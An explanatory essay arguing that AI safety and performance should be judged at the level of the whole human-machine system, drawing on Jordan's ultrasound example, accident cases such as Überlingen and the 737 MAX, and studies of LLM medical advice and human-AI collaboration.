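# Judging AI as part of a human-machine system: safety and performance at planetary scale

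## What does it mean to treat AI as part of a larger system?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a trained program that turns inputs into predictions, text or actions. It is usually part of a larger system. Other software feeds it data and displays its output, people act on that output, companies set targets for those people, and laws bind the companies. Many engineers, statisticians and social scientists hold that the whole system should be judged, and that testing the model alone can be misleading.

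The claim has two forms, one about safety and one about performance. The first is that nobody can call a model safe without knowing who will use it, for what purpose and under which rules, since parts that each work properly can cause harm in combination. The second is that a model with excellent test scores may leave doctors or drivers no better off, since the benefit also depends on what they do with its output. In both forms, safety and performance are emergent properties, which means they arise from how the parts interact and can't be determined by examining any one part. Someone can accept one form and doubt the other. For example, they might agree that a hospital's results depend on its staff as much as on its software, but still think that some dangers come from the model itself.

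### The white spots

In the essay *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* (2019), Michael I. Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes an ultrasound scan of his pregnant wife. A geneticist pointed to white spots around the heart of the fetus, said they were markers for Down syndrome, and put the risk at 1 in 20. Amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb with a needle, could show whether the fetus had the condition, but it carried a risk of roughly 1 in 300 of killing the fetus.

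Jordan looked up where the numbers came from. A British study from about ten years earlier had established the spots as a predictor. But the clinic's machine had a few hundred more pixels per square inch than the one in that study, so he concluded that the spots were probably noise, too fine for the older machine to show. When he told the geneticist, she replied that this would explain why diagnoses had gone up a few years before, when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the amniocentesis, and their daughter was born healthy.

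On Jordan's account, the mistake came from using an old rule with a new machine, and an inspector who checked either one alone would have found no fault. The scanner was better than its predecessor. The British study was, as far as anyone knew, right about the images it used. The geneticist applied a published rule as its publishers intended, and amniocentesis gives a reliable answer. Jordan calls this a problem of "provenance", a term from database research that covers where data arose, what people inferred from them, and whether those inferences still apply to the case at hand.

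The strength of a marker is its likelihood ratio, which is the share of affected fetuses that show it divided by the share of unaffected fetuses that show it. Multiplying the odds before the scan by this ratio gives the odds after it. For an isolated spot and Down syndrome, *Modernizing reporting and communication of isolated echogenic intracardiac foci* (Oyelese, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the ratio at about 1.5 to 3. If 15% of affected and 5% of unaffected fetuses show the spot on the old machine, the ratio is 3. If the new machine adds spurious spots in a further 17% of each group, the shares become 32% and 22%, and the ratio falls to about 1.45. A clinic that still multiplies by 3 will tell a woman with a prior risk of 1 in 100 that her risk is now about 3%, when it is about 1.4%.

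The 17% figure is real. *Echogenic intracardiac focus* (2003), a study of 200 randomly selected pregnancies in San Francisco, found true spots in 5.5% of the fetuses and false ones in 17%. But it attributes the false spots to specular reflection, in which ultrasound bounces off a surface inside the heart much as light bounces off a mirror. This can happen with almost any patient, whatever the pixel count. There is therefore good evidence for Jordan's suspicion of false positives, but less for his explanation of them. *Echogenic intracardiac foci detection and location in the second-trimester ultrasound* (Jones, Battaglia and colleagues, 2024) does connect improved ultrasound with more frequent findings of spots, while the rate of congenital abnormality has stayed constant. It also cites estimates that the spots appear in anywhere from 0.17% to 20% of pregnancies, a surprisingly wide range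 for a supposedly fixed marker.

Testing the rule on images from the new scanner would have caught the error, and so would counting spots before and after the purchase. The geneticist had even noticed the rise in spots. But both checks concern a combination of parts, and apparently nobody at the clinic was responsible for running them.

### From imitating people to building infrastructure

Jordan concluded from the episode that a new branch of engineering was needed to build what he called "planetary-scale inference-and-decision-making systems". Such a system gathers measurements in many places, draws conclusions from them and acts on those conclusions somewhere else, with no expert checking each time whether they still hold.

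He set this beside two other aims. Human-imitative AI is the attempt to build machines that think or act like people. Intelligence augmentation uses computation to extend what people can do, as a search engine extends memory. Intelligent infrastructure is a web of computation, data and physical things that makes people's surroundings safer and more supportive. The medical system in his story is an example. When the essay first appeared on Medium, the Computing Community Consortium (2018), an American body that promotes computing research, summarised his complaint as being that public talk about AI can keep people from seeing the full range of these possibilities.

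Jordan argues that success at imitation is neither necessary nor sufficient for the other two aims. For example, he suggests that a good network of self-driving cars might look more like air-traffic control, with vehicles exchanging information, than like today's roads with an artificial driver in each car. This point holds even if his 2019 estimate of how far imitation had come does not. Barbara Grosz (2019), in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan’s article “Artificial Intelligence”*, agreed that the field needs an engineering discipline, but thought the essay missed a historical lesson and a crucial dimension of the engineering problem.

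The ultrasound story is incomplete because everyone in it is trying to help. In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, Jordan (2025) also considers people who want different things, know different things and change their behaviour to suit themselves. He insists that designers treat social welfare as a goal from the start.

His simplest illustration involves mice in a maze with two branches, the left holding twice as much food as the right. A single mouse does best by always going left, but real mice go left only about two times in three, which works better for a group. If there are 30 mice, with 20 portions of food on the left and 10 on the right, and they all go left, 10 mice go hungry while 10 portions go uneaten. If 20 go left and 10 go right, every mouse eats. An evaluator who tested one mouse at a time would pick the wrong strategy for the group.

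The same thing can happen with contracts. Jordan describes a platform that gives users access to credit for a fee, learns from their data and sells the data to outside buyers. Each deal benefits both of its parties, but the sale means that users lose privacy without limit and get nothing more in return. They may well leave, and then both deals collapse. One remedy is for the platform to add noise to the data, at a level set in its contract that an auditor can check. Users prefer more noise, but buyers pay less for noisier data. To predict how much noise the platform will choose, an analyst has to model all three parties together as a game and look for an equilibrium, a state in which no party gains by changing only its own strategy.

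Incentives also affect what a test result means. Jordan imagines a regulator that decides which self-driving vehicles may go on sale. Suppose, for illustration, that its test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe vehicles, that each test costs a company $10 million, and that approval is worth $1 billion. A company that privately knows its vehicle is unsafe then has an expected payoff of $50 million from each attempt, five times the cost of the test. Companies will then submit many unsafe vehicles, and the share of approved vehicles that are unsafe will depend on prices as well as on the test's accuracy. More test drives would reduce the statistical uncertainty, but they would not by themselves remove a company's reason to hide what it knows. Jordan proposes a menu of contracts whose prices and payoffs lead companies to act on their private knowledge in a way that lets the regulator control its errors.

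These are designs and models, and he offers little evidence of how they turn out. His one working example is United Masters, a company that connects musicians with listeners and with brands that pay to use their songs. He sits on its board and reports that it has signed more than 1.5 million musicians, but that figure doesn't show what they earn. He says of the field as a whole, "We are winging it." He notes that chemical and electrical engineering matured by developing modules that people could design separately, combine and repair. He complains that AI does not yet have parts that engineers can combine with that kind of confidence, though he doesn't object to parts as such.

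### An older idea from the coal mines

Researchers at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London had reached a similar view well before most workplaces had computers. Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth studied English coal mines after the Second World War and published *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* in 1951. Under the older methods, a small group of miners carried out the whole cycle of getting coal and supervised itself. The mechanised longwall method was modelled on the factory and split the cycle among shifts, each with its own narrow task.

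Unlike a factory, a mine cannot hold its surroundings steady, because roofs shift and seams change. Under the new arrangement, trouble on one shift became the next shift's problem, and no group was responsible for the whole. The machinery could cut coal well, and Trist and Bamforth traced the difficulties to the fit between the machinery and the organisation of the work. The Tavistock researchers came to argue that designers should shape the two together, which they called joint optimisation. The term *sociotechnical system* grew out of this work and means a system whose results depend jointly on its technology and its social organisation.

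### Model, product and human-machine system

An evaluator's standard for a good result depends on where they draw the system's boundary. One hypothetical example is a program that looks for white spots in ultrasound images.

The *model* is the trained program by itself, which takes an image and outputs a probability that the image contains a spot. An evaluator can score it against experts' judgements, although experts disagree. In a Welsh study that Jones and colleagues review, a quality panel confirmed only 615 of the 858 recorded spots.

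The *product* is the model and what the manufacturer sells with it: the scanner, the software's threshold for raising a flag, the screen, and the wording of the automatic report. Moving the threshold changes how many women are flagged, even though the model stays the same. Jordan's mismatch between rule and scanner would show up at this level if someone tested the two together.

The *human-machine system* includes the people who use, run or are affected by the product, and the rules they work under. Judging it means asking how many parents learn something true and useful, how many worry for nothing, and how many healthy pregnancies end because of a needless procedure. The answers can change even if the product doesn't. Since 2011, doctors have been able to screen for Down syndrome with a test of DNA fragments in the mother's blood, which finds over 99% of cases. After a low-risk result, the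 remaining risk is typically below 1 in 10,000, as Oyelese and colleagues report, so a spot that triples it still leaves it below about 3 in 10,000. The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine therefore advises against diagnostic testing for chromosomal disorders solely because of an isolated marker after a negative screen. Even a perfectly accurate spot detector would now add little to that decision.

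It could still do harm. American patients often see their ultrasound report before any clinician has explained it. Oyelese and colleagues describe a study of women whose scans showed choroid plexus cysts, a similarly harmless finding in the fetal brain. Clinicians told 82% of them that the cyst was probably benign, yet weeks later 62% still believed it posed some risk, which a score for detecting cysts would not measure.

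"The human" in such a system is several people with different powers. A *user* takes the output for their own purposes, as the obstetrician does when deciding what to recommend. An *operator*, perhaps the head of imaging in a hospital, runs or supervises the system or can stop it. The sonographer is a *worker*, and the software may set her tasks and pace whether or not she has any say over it. *Designers* include the engineers and whoever wrote the clinic's rule on when to offer amniocentesis. The pregnant woman is an *affected person*, who bears the consequences even if she never touches the software. She also becomes a user when she opens the report at home. A *human in the loop* is anyone whose input, approval or correction is part of how the system reaches its result. The term doesn't imply that this person has the time, knowledge or authority to change anything.

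### What scale changes

Planetary scale here means operation across countries, with so many people or decisions that nobody can review each case. An error that occurs once in a million decisions would rarely appear in a single clinic, but it would occur a thousand times a day in a service that makes a billion decisions daily. A reviewer who spends one minute on each case gets through 480 in an eight-hour day, so checking all billion would take more than two million reviewers. People can inspect samples, alarms and complaints, but somebody has to choose which cases they see.

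Shared rules can also lead many people to make the same error at once. One doctor's misconception harms only that doctor's patients, but a published risk figure can mislead every clinic that applies it to the wrong images. Jordan estimated that many thousands of people worldwide had received the same diagnosis on the same day as his family, and that some babies had died needlessly after amniocentesis. His estimate is hard to confirm. With roughly 130 million births a year and spots in 4.6% of pregnancies, the pooled rate that Jones and colleagues calculate, about 16,000 fetuses a day would show a spot if every pregnancy had a scan. Many pregnancies had no scan, and not every couple would have heard odds as alarming as 1 in 20, so "thousands" is possible but towards the upper end of the plausible range.

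Use in other countries brings in populations that the original study never sampled. Oyelese and colleagues report spots in 4% to 7% of fetuses with normal chromosomes, but in as many as 25% to 30% of fetuses of Asian descent. Unless affected fetuses in those populations also show spots correspondingly more often, a spot is much weaker evidence there than the original figures suggest.

Large numbers do have the advantage of making small changes easier to detect. In a clinic with 200 scans, a rise in spots from 5% to 7% means 14 cases instead of 10, which could easily be chance. Across 200,000 scans it means 14,000 instead of 10,000, and chance is no longer a serious explanation. But to detect the rise, the clinics have to pool their records and note which machine took each image.

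## How can a system cause harm when every part works?

In the ultrasound clinic, the scanner took sharp pictures and the geneticist applied a published rule, yet together they produced a misleading figure. Engineers know the same pattern from crashes. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson (2011) calls it a component interaction accident, and her first example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious electrical signals, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed. The software therefore shut down the engines while the lander was still in the air, and it crashed even though the legs and the software had both met their requirements.

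### Reliability and safety

Leveson's argument depends on the distinction between reliability and safety. *Reliability* is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. A part fails when it does not perform its intended function. *Safety* is the absence of accidents, which are events that cause an unplanned and unacceptable loss to people, property or the mission.

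A specification covers only the situations its writers had in mind, and two sensible specifications can cause harm when combined. Testing each part against its own specification will not reveal such harm. The lander's software could have passed any number of these tests without making the crash less likely, because the crash followed from what the software was supposed to do.

The software's requirement was wrong, and a test with realistic signals from the legs would have exposed the error. The claim that "no part failed" is persuasive partly because of how Leveson defines failure. But to design that test, someone had to know both that the legs produced spurious signals and that the software was reading them, and they could not have learned both from the specification of either part alone.

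Reliability isn't necessary for safety either. A part that often fails does no harm if it always fails into a safe state, and operators sometimes prevent an accident by departing from a procedure that doesn't suit the circumstances. Reliability and safety can even conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse. A chemical plant can make its product very reliably while releasing poison into the neighbourhood.

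This is the sense in which safety is an emergent property, like the distance between two aircraft, which is a fact about the pair.

### Chains, slices and control

People usually explain an accident as a chain of events, in which removing any link would have prevented the loss. Leveson describes such a chain for the 1984 gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed 2,000 people by conservative estimates. A worker washes pipes without inserting a safety disk, water leaks into a chemical tank, an explosion follows, a relief valve opens, and the wind carries the gas into a populated area. The company and the Indian government blamed the worker.

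She objects that the analyst chooses where the chain begins, and that this choice affects what gets repaired. In 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor gave way, taking the control cables with it, but the pilot managed to land. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and decided that it only had to stop handlers from forcing the door shut. Less than two years later a cargo door opened on a full DC-10 near Paris, the floor collapsed, and 346 people died. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not order changes that removed the hazard from every DC-10 until after this crash.

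The "Swiss cheese" model, associated with the psychologist James Reason, replaces the chain with a row of defences. Each defence is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, objects that this model assumes failure is random. The objection is a little unfair to Reason, who traced many of the holes to decisions by designers and managers, but it is fair to raise against anyone who multiplies the slices' failure rates together as if they were independent.

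Leveson treats accidents as failures of control. In her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), the analyst names the losses to avoid, then draws the system as a hierarchy that includes regulators, managers, operators and machines. As Kroll and colleagues summarise it, the drawing shows which components can act on others and what feedback they get. The analyst searches it for paths to a hazard, a state that leads to a loss when outside conditions are bad. The best remedy is to redesign the system so that the hazard is impossible, and the next best is to add a control that returns the system to a safe state. STPA, Leveson's procedure for finding hazards, starts from such a drawing.

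The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* makes the contrast clearer. It capsized after leaving Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. A chain of events might start with the assistant boatswain, who was asleep in his cabin when he should have been closing the doors. Someone looking for failures of control would ask how the captain was meant to know they were open. He could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light. The first officer had left the deck before departure to keep to the schedule, as officers commonly did. The car deck had no dividers, so the water ran to one side as the ship turned. Leveson says that those making decisions about the ship, the harbour and the timetable each acted "reliably" on the information they had. This seems right about the planners, but not about the assistant boatswain.

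More controls do not always help. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safeguards add complexity, which can bring new accidents. Leveson answers, and Kroll and colleagues agree, that an added control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and check it against that model. The collision over Überlingen shows what can happen when a safeguard doesn't fit the system around it.

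### Two orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner was flying west towards Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying north towards Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. As a last resort, both aircraft also carried TCAS, a system that uses radio signals between aircraft to calculate how soon they will meet. About 35 seconds before then, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend, which works only if neither crew does the opposite of what it is told.

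The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* describes the last minute before the two aircraft collided. At 21:34:49 the controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued a climb command to the Tupolev and a descend command to the Boeing. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the climb command, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's captain followed the TCAS command. Both aircraft descended and collided 43 seconds after the controller's first order, killing all 71 people on board.

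*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air-accident bureau, the BFU, lists no technical defects in either aircraft and no evidence of a TCAS malfunction. But the rules for using TCAS contradicted each other. One passage in the Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. Another described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions, with TCAS as an aid for crews who had no contact with a controller. The Boeing operator's manual clearly put TCAS first.

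Given this, the Tupolev crew's share of the blame is debatable. According to the FAA, both crews followed the procedures their airlines had taught them. The BFU lists the Tupolev's descent against its TCAS advisory and the controller's late instruction as immediate causes, and the contradictory rules as one of the systemic causes.

Several other things had also gone wrong at Überlingen, so it is not a pure case of harm from working parts. A controller in Karlsruhe saw a warning on his screen two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by telephone, because the main lines there were out of service for maintenance and the backup had a defect. The Zurich controller's visual warning was also unavailable that night. He was alone at two workstations because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years.

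But the two orders could have contradicted each other even with all the equipment working, and the controller wasn't automatically told what TCAS had instructed the crews to do. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller missed the message, partly because another aircraft was calling him on a different frequency.

The case also shows that multiplying failure rates can underestimate risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a controller lets a dangerous conflict develop once in 10,000 encounters, and that TCAS fails to resolve one conflict in 100. If the two failures are independent, one encounter in a million ends in a collision. Now suppose that in half of those conflicts the controller gives a late order that leads one crew to act against TCAS, and the aircraft collide. The collision rate is then at least one in 20,000 encounters, fifty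 times as high, even though the TCAS equipment is just as reliable.

In its first recommendation, three months after the accident, the BFU said pilots should follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. Two Japan Air Lines aircraft had already nearly collided in January 2001, when one followed a controller's mistaken order to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. The other was descending as its own TCAS instructed. A last-moment dive prevented the collision but seriously injured nine people. Japanese investigators sent their recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization a few weeks after Überlingen.

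### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. Boeing had added MCAS so that the MAX would feel to pilots like the previous generation of 737s (Fortune, 2020).

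Boeing had already used MCAS on the KC-46, a military tanker. Kroll and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Joseph Herkert and colleagues, say that Boeing presented its success on the tanker to regulators as sufficient evidence for the MAX. But the system differed in key ways on the MAX, and pilots did not learn of the differences. The tanker's record could show that MCAS worked with the tanker's equipment, crews and training. To use that record as evidence for the MAX, an engineer would have had to show that those conditions still held or that the differences did not matter.

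On the MAX, MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* lists this among the nine factors that Indonesian investigators identified in the first crash. The sensor failed in both accidents, so again a part broke. But sensors sometimes break, and the design depended on the pilots to recover when this one did.

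AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators' conclusion that Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond were incorrect. The article says Boeing assumed pilots would react within three seconds, while AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* puts the figure at about four. In effect, Boeing had specified a response time for pilots that its own test had already contradicted. According to Fortune, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in 2012.

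Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) treats two fatal crashes of a "compliant airplane" as clear evidence that the regulatory system was flawed. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blame faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and weak oversight by the FAA.

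World of Aviation reports that after the crashes, Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare readings from two sensors. A conventional analysis of what would happen if one sensor failed could have led to the same change. The MAX therefore gives less support than the Mars lander to the claim that parts can all work and still cause a loss. It is better evidence that a subsystem with a good record in one system may not work as well in another.

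### From aircraft to AI

The title *Unsafe at any AUC* refers to Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*. AUC stands for "area under the curve", a common score for programs that sort cases into two groups. It is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Kroll and colleagues argue that a high AUC cannot make a harmful system safe. If the harm is mass surveillance, for example, recognizing people more accurately may increase it.

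They think AI developers repeat several mistakes from earlier disasters, including poor perception of risk. In a widely cited case, an American program that selected patients for extra care used the cost of past treatment to measure how ill people were. But less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program systematically underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had been concerned about bias and still missed this. Testing how well the program predicted costs would not have revealed the problem, because it could predict them perfectly and still choose the wrong patients.

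Incentives can make things worse, since companies tend to reward growth and new releases, and their safety reviewers often can't stop a launch. Even a good test is of little use if managers won't accept the result. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found in a test that the bank was exposed to rising interest rates, and then changed core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, rising rates led to losses on bonds and a run on the bank.

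Kroll and colleagues also object when developers treat benchmark scores for bias, toxicity or alignment as proof of safety. They consider such tests necessary, but the tests measure only one component of the system. For example, a model might add a warning to every answer about drug doses, while a phone app shortens long answers to fit the screen. Both work as designed, but a user may see the dose without the warning. A benchmark run on the model's full answers would not detect this problem, because those answers always include the warning.

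The evidence for these lessons comes from cases chosen because they were disasters. Plenty of organisations have tight schedules and profit targets without suffering a catastrophe, and the paper doesn't compare them with those that did. Its evidence is good reason to look for these problems, but it can't show how much each one raises the risk.

### Can the comparison survive weekly updates?

Aircraft have written specifications, and public bodies investigate crashes. At Überlingen, investigators could combine flight recorders, cockpit recordings, radar tracks and the memory of a TCAS computer. AI products can change from week to week, and often nobody has written down what the model should do in a particular case, because it learned its behaviour from examples. By Leveson's definition, a part with no stated or assumed requirements cannot fail, so it isn't always clear what "every part works"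 means for a language model. Kroll and colleagues leave open whether STAMP has to change to deal with this.

Frequent change is a problem for tests of the model too, because each update raises the question of whether evidence about the old version still applies, much like the question about the tanker and the MAX. Aircraft designs are also less fixed than the comparison suggests. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967.

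Kroll and colleagues reply that the technology industry already knows how to manage complex systems that never stop changing. Their example is site reliability engineering, the discipline that large internet companies use to keep their services running. Engineers define the losses they want to avoid, such as lost data or an unavailable service. They rehearse disasters, study what went wrong after each incident, and agree in advance on when to delay new features. If a team promises that its service will be available 99.9% of the time, it has an "error budget" of about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are gone, the team can hold back further launches until the service is stable. Software tools also record every version automatically, which helps engineers trace what changed, although teams often keep poor records of why.

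The paper acknowledges that this precedent has limits. Site reliability engineering accepts some failure, whereas safety engineering tries to eliminate the losses it has defined. Site reliability engineering also depends on executives keeping to the budget when they would rather launch. They have a business reason to keep to it, because customers leave a service that keeps going down. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues think the pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulation.

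Such harm is also harder to detect than an outage. An outage shows up within minutes, and engineers can often reverse the update that caused it. When a program passes over a sick patient because her past care cost little, no alarm goes off, and the team cannot keep an error budget for such losses because it doesn't count them.

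## Do a model's test scores predict what people achieve with it?

Accidents are rare and have many causes, so it is hard to tell how much a poor fit between people and machines contributed to any particular accident. Performance is easier to measure because researchers can give the same task to a model alone, to people alone and to people using the model, and compare the results. If test scores were a good guide, people with a high-scoring model would do clearly better than people without one.

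### Ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, made this comparison for medical advice from large language models (LLMs), text-producing systems that many people now consult about their health. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario includes irrelevant details, as a real case would.

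The doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the agreed answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each chatted with one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a course of action and named every condition they thought relevant. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

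When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group, which used a search engine, did about as well as the chatbot users on the course of action and better at naming relevant conditions. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users succeeded, for example, that ratio would imply a success rate of about 47% in the control group. Yet the chatbots had done far better than either group at naming conditions when they worked from the full text.

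### Where the right answer got lost

The transcripts show that correct answers were lost at two points. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when working alone, but 65.7% of the time in conversations with users. Llama 3 fell from 99.2% to 67.0%, and Command R+ from 90.8% to 73.2%. Command R+ scored lowest alone and highest in conversation, although the margins of error are wide enough for chance to explain the change in order. Roughly a quarter of the correct answers were lost before users had to decide anything, and about half of the rest were missing from users' final answers.

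The first loss happened largely because people left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, with a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

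The second loss is more surprising, because the models had already shown users the right condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Users ended up naming an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

Some of this loss comes from the scoring, which required only one match and didn't penalize wrong guesses. Longer lists therefore had a better chance of succeeding, and users gave short ones. But this can't explain the results for the course of action, where everybody gave a single answer. GPT-4o and Command R+ did significantly better alone on that question than any group of users did. Llama 3 also did better than its users, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

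People used the models in very different ways. Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to bring up. One participant trusted the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident", while another held back information to use as a check on the model's suggestions. The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended calling part of an American telephone number and then the Australian emergency number. Some users noticed such errors and steered the conversation back.

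### Why cheaper tests missed the problem

Trials with hundreds of people are slow and expensive, so developers often rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Bean and colleagues checked whether MedQA, a popular benchmark made of medical licensing exam questions, would have predicted their results. They selected the 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios.

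The models usually scored above 60% on the exam questions, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than its users' score for the course of action, and in all 30 it was higher than their score for the conditions. In several cases the model scored over 80% while its users scored below 20%.

The MedQA scores were mostly uncorrelated with the users' results, so they didn't show which scenarios would give people trouble. This was a larger problem than overestimating those results, because an evaluator could correct a constant overestimate by subtracting it. The writer of an exam question has already chosen the facts a doctor needs and put them into medical language, and the question comes with a short list of possible answers. The test therefore leaves out both steps at which participants lost the right answer.

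Simulated patients, which seem to offer a way round this, did much better than real people. GPT-4o played the patient, with instructions to use lay language and pretend to have no medical knowledge, and consulted each of the three models. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

The simulated patients were also far more alike than the real users. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. When simulated patients scored 10 percentage points higher on a scenario, real users scored only about 2 to 3 points higher on the course of action, and no higher on the conditions. The simulation included a conversation, but each patient was a language model given a written case. It probably passed on the details more completely than a worried person would,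 and ten copies of one model are a poor sample of the public.

These comparisons rest on ten scenarios and three models, and their margins of error are wide. They are good evidence that the two substitutes failed here, but weaker evidence that no benchmark could do better. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might panic or describe it more carefully.

The models are also old. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and GPT-4o is now several generations behind the leading models. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but leave open whether users will benefit. A model that asked better follow-up questions could reduce the first loss, and one that explained which possibility mattered most could reduce the second. The model's exam score could change independently of both skills.

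### Augmentation and synergy

Whether humans and AI are "better together" depends on what the pair is compared with. *Augmentation* means that the pair does better than the person alone, and *synergy* means that it does better than either the person or the model alone. Suppose a radiologist reads 70% of a set of scans correctly, a model reads 90% correctly, and the two together read 85% correctly. This is augmentation but not synergy, because the pair scores 15 points higher than the radiologist alone but 5 points lower than the model alone.

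The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from many experiments, mostly involving older AI that classifies or predicts rather than generating text or images. It put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people working with AI beat people alone by 0.64, which is augmentation. They fell 0.23 short of the better of the person or the AI working alone, so there was no synergy.

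The pattern holds for newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People working with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

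The synergy figure is less reliable. It rests on only 171 comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. It is also slightly biased against the pair, at least when the person and the AI are closely matched. The pair is compared with whichever of them scored higher alone, and sometimes that score was higher only by luck.

The same analysis contains the best evidence that a model's performance on its own matters. The strongest predictor of whether AI helped people was whether the AI or the person did better alone. People gained a lot from the AI when it was stronger, but not when they were. An evaluator can therefore learn something about the likely benefit from a model's score if the model and the people have been tested on the same task, but much less from an exam score without that comparison.

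Bean and colleagues found no gain even though their models were much better than people at naming conditions. One possible reason is that the models had to learn about each case from the user, whereas a system that reads a scan or a document directly does not depend on the user's description. The control group also had search engines, so the comparison was with people who already had some help.

Augmentation and synergy were both greater when people and AI handled different parts of a task, and augmentation was greater when the AI explained its output. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may also differ from others in many other ways. The results also vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular workplace. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers themselves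 checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Synergy does happen in some settings. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) used programming tasks with vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code to make them hard for AI, and tedious work to make them slow for people. Models alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, programmers alone 18.89%, and programmers with AI 31.11%. But the researchers chose the tasks to produce this result, accepting a type of task only if a standard model solved at most 5% of its examples and no other leading model solved more than 10%. The experiment therefore can't show how common synergy is in ordinary programming.

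Working with AI sometimes makes people better at one part of a job and worse at another. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank. The teams with AI produced 50% more ads per worker and wrote better text, but the all-human teams produced better images. A single score for each ad as a whole would hide this difference, which a manager could use to divide the work.

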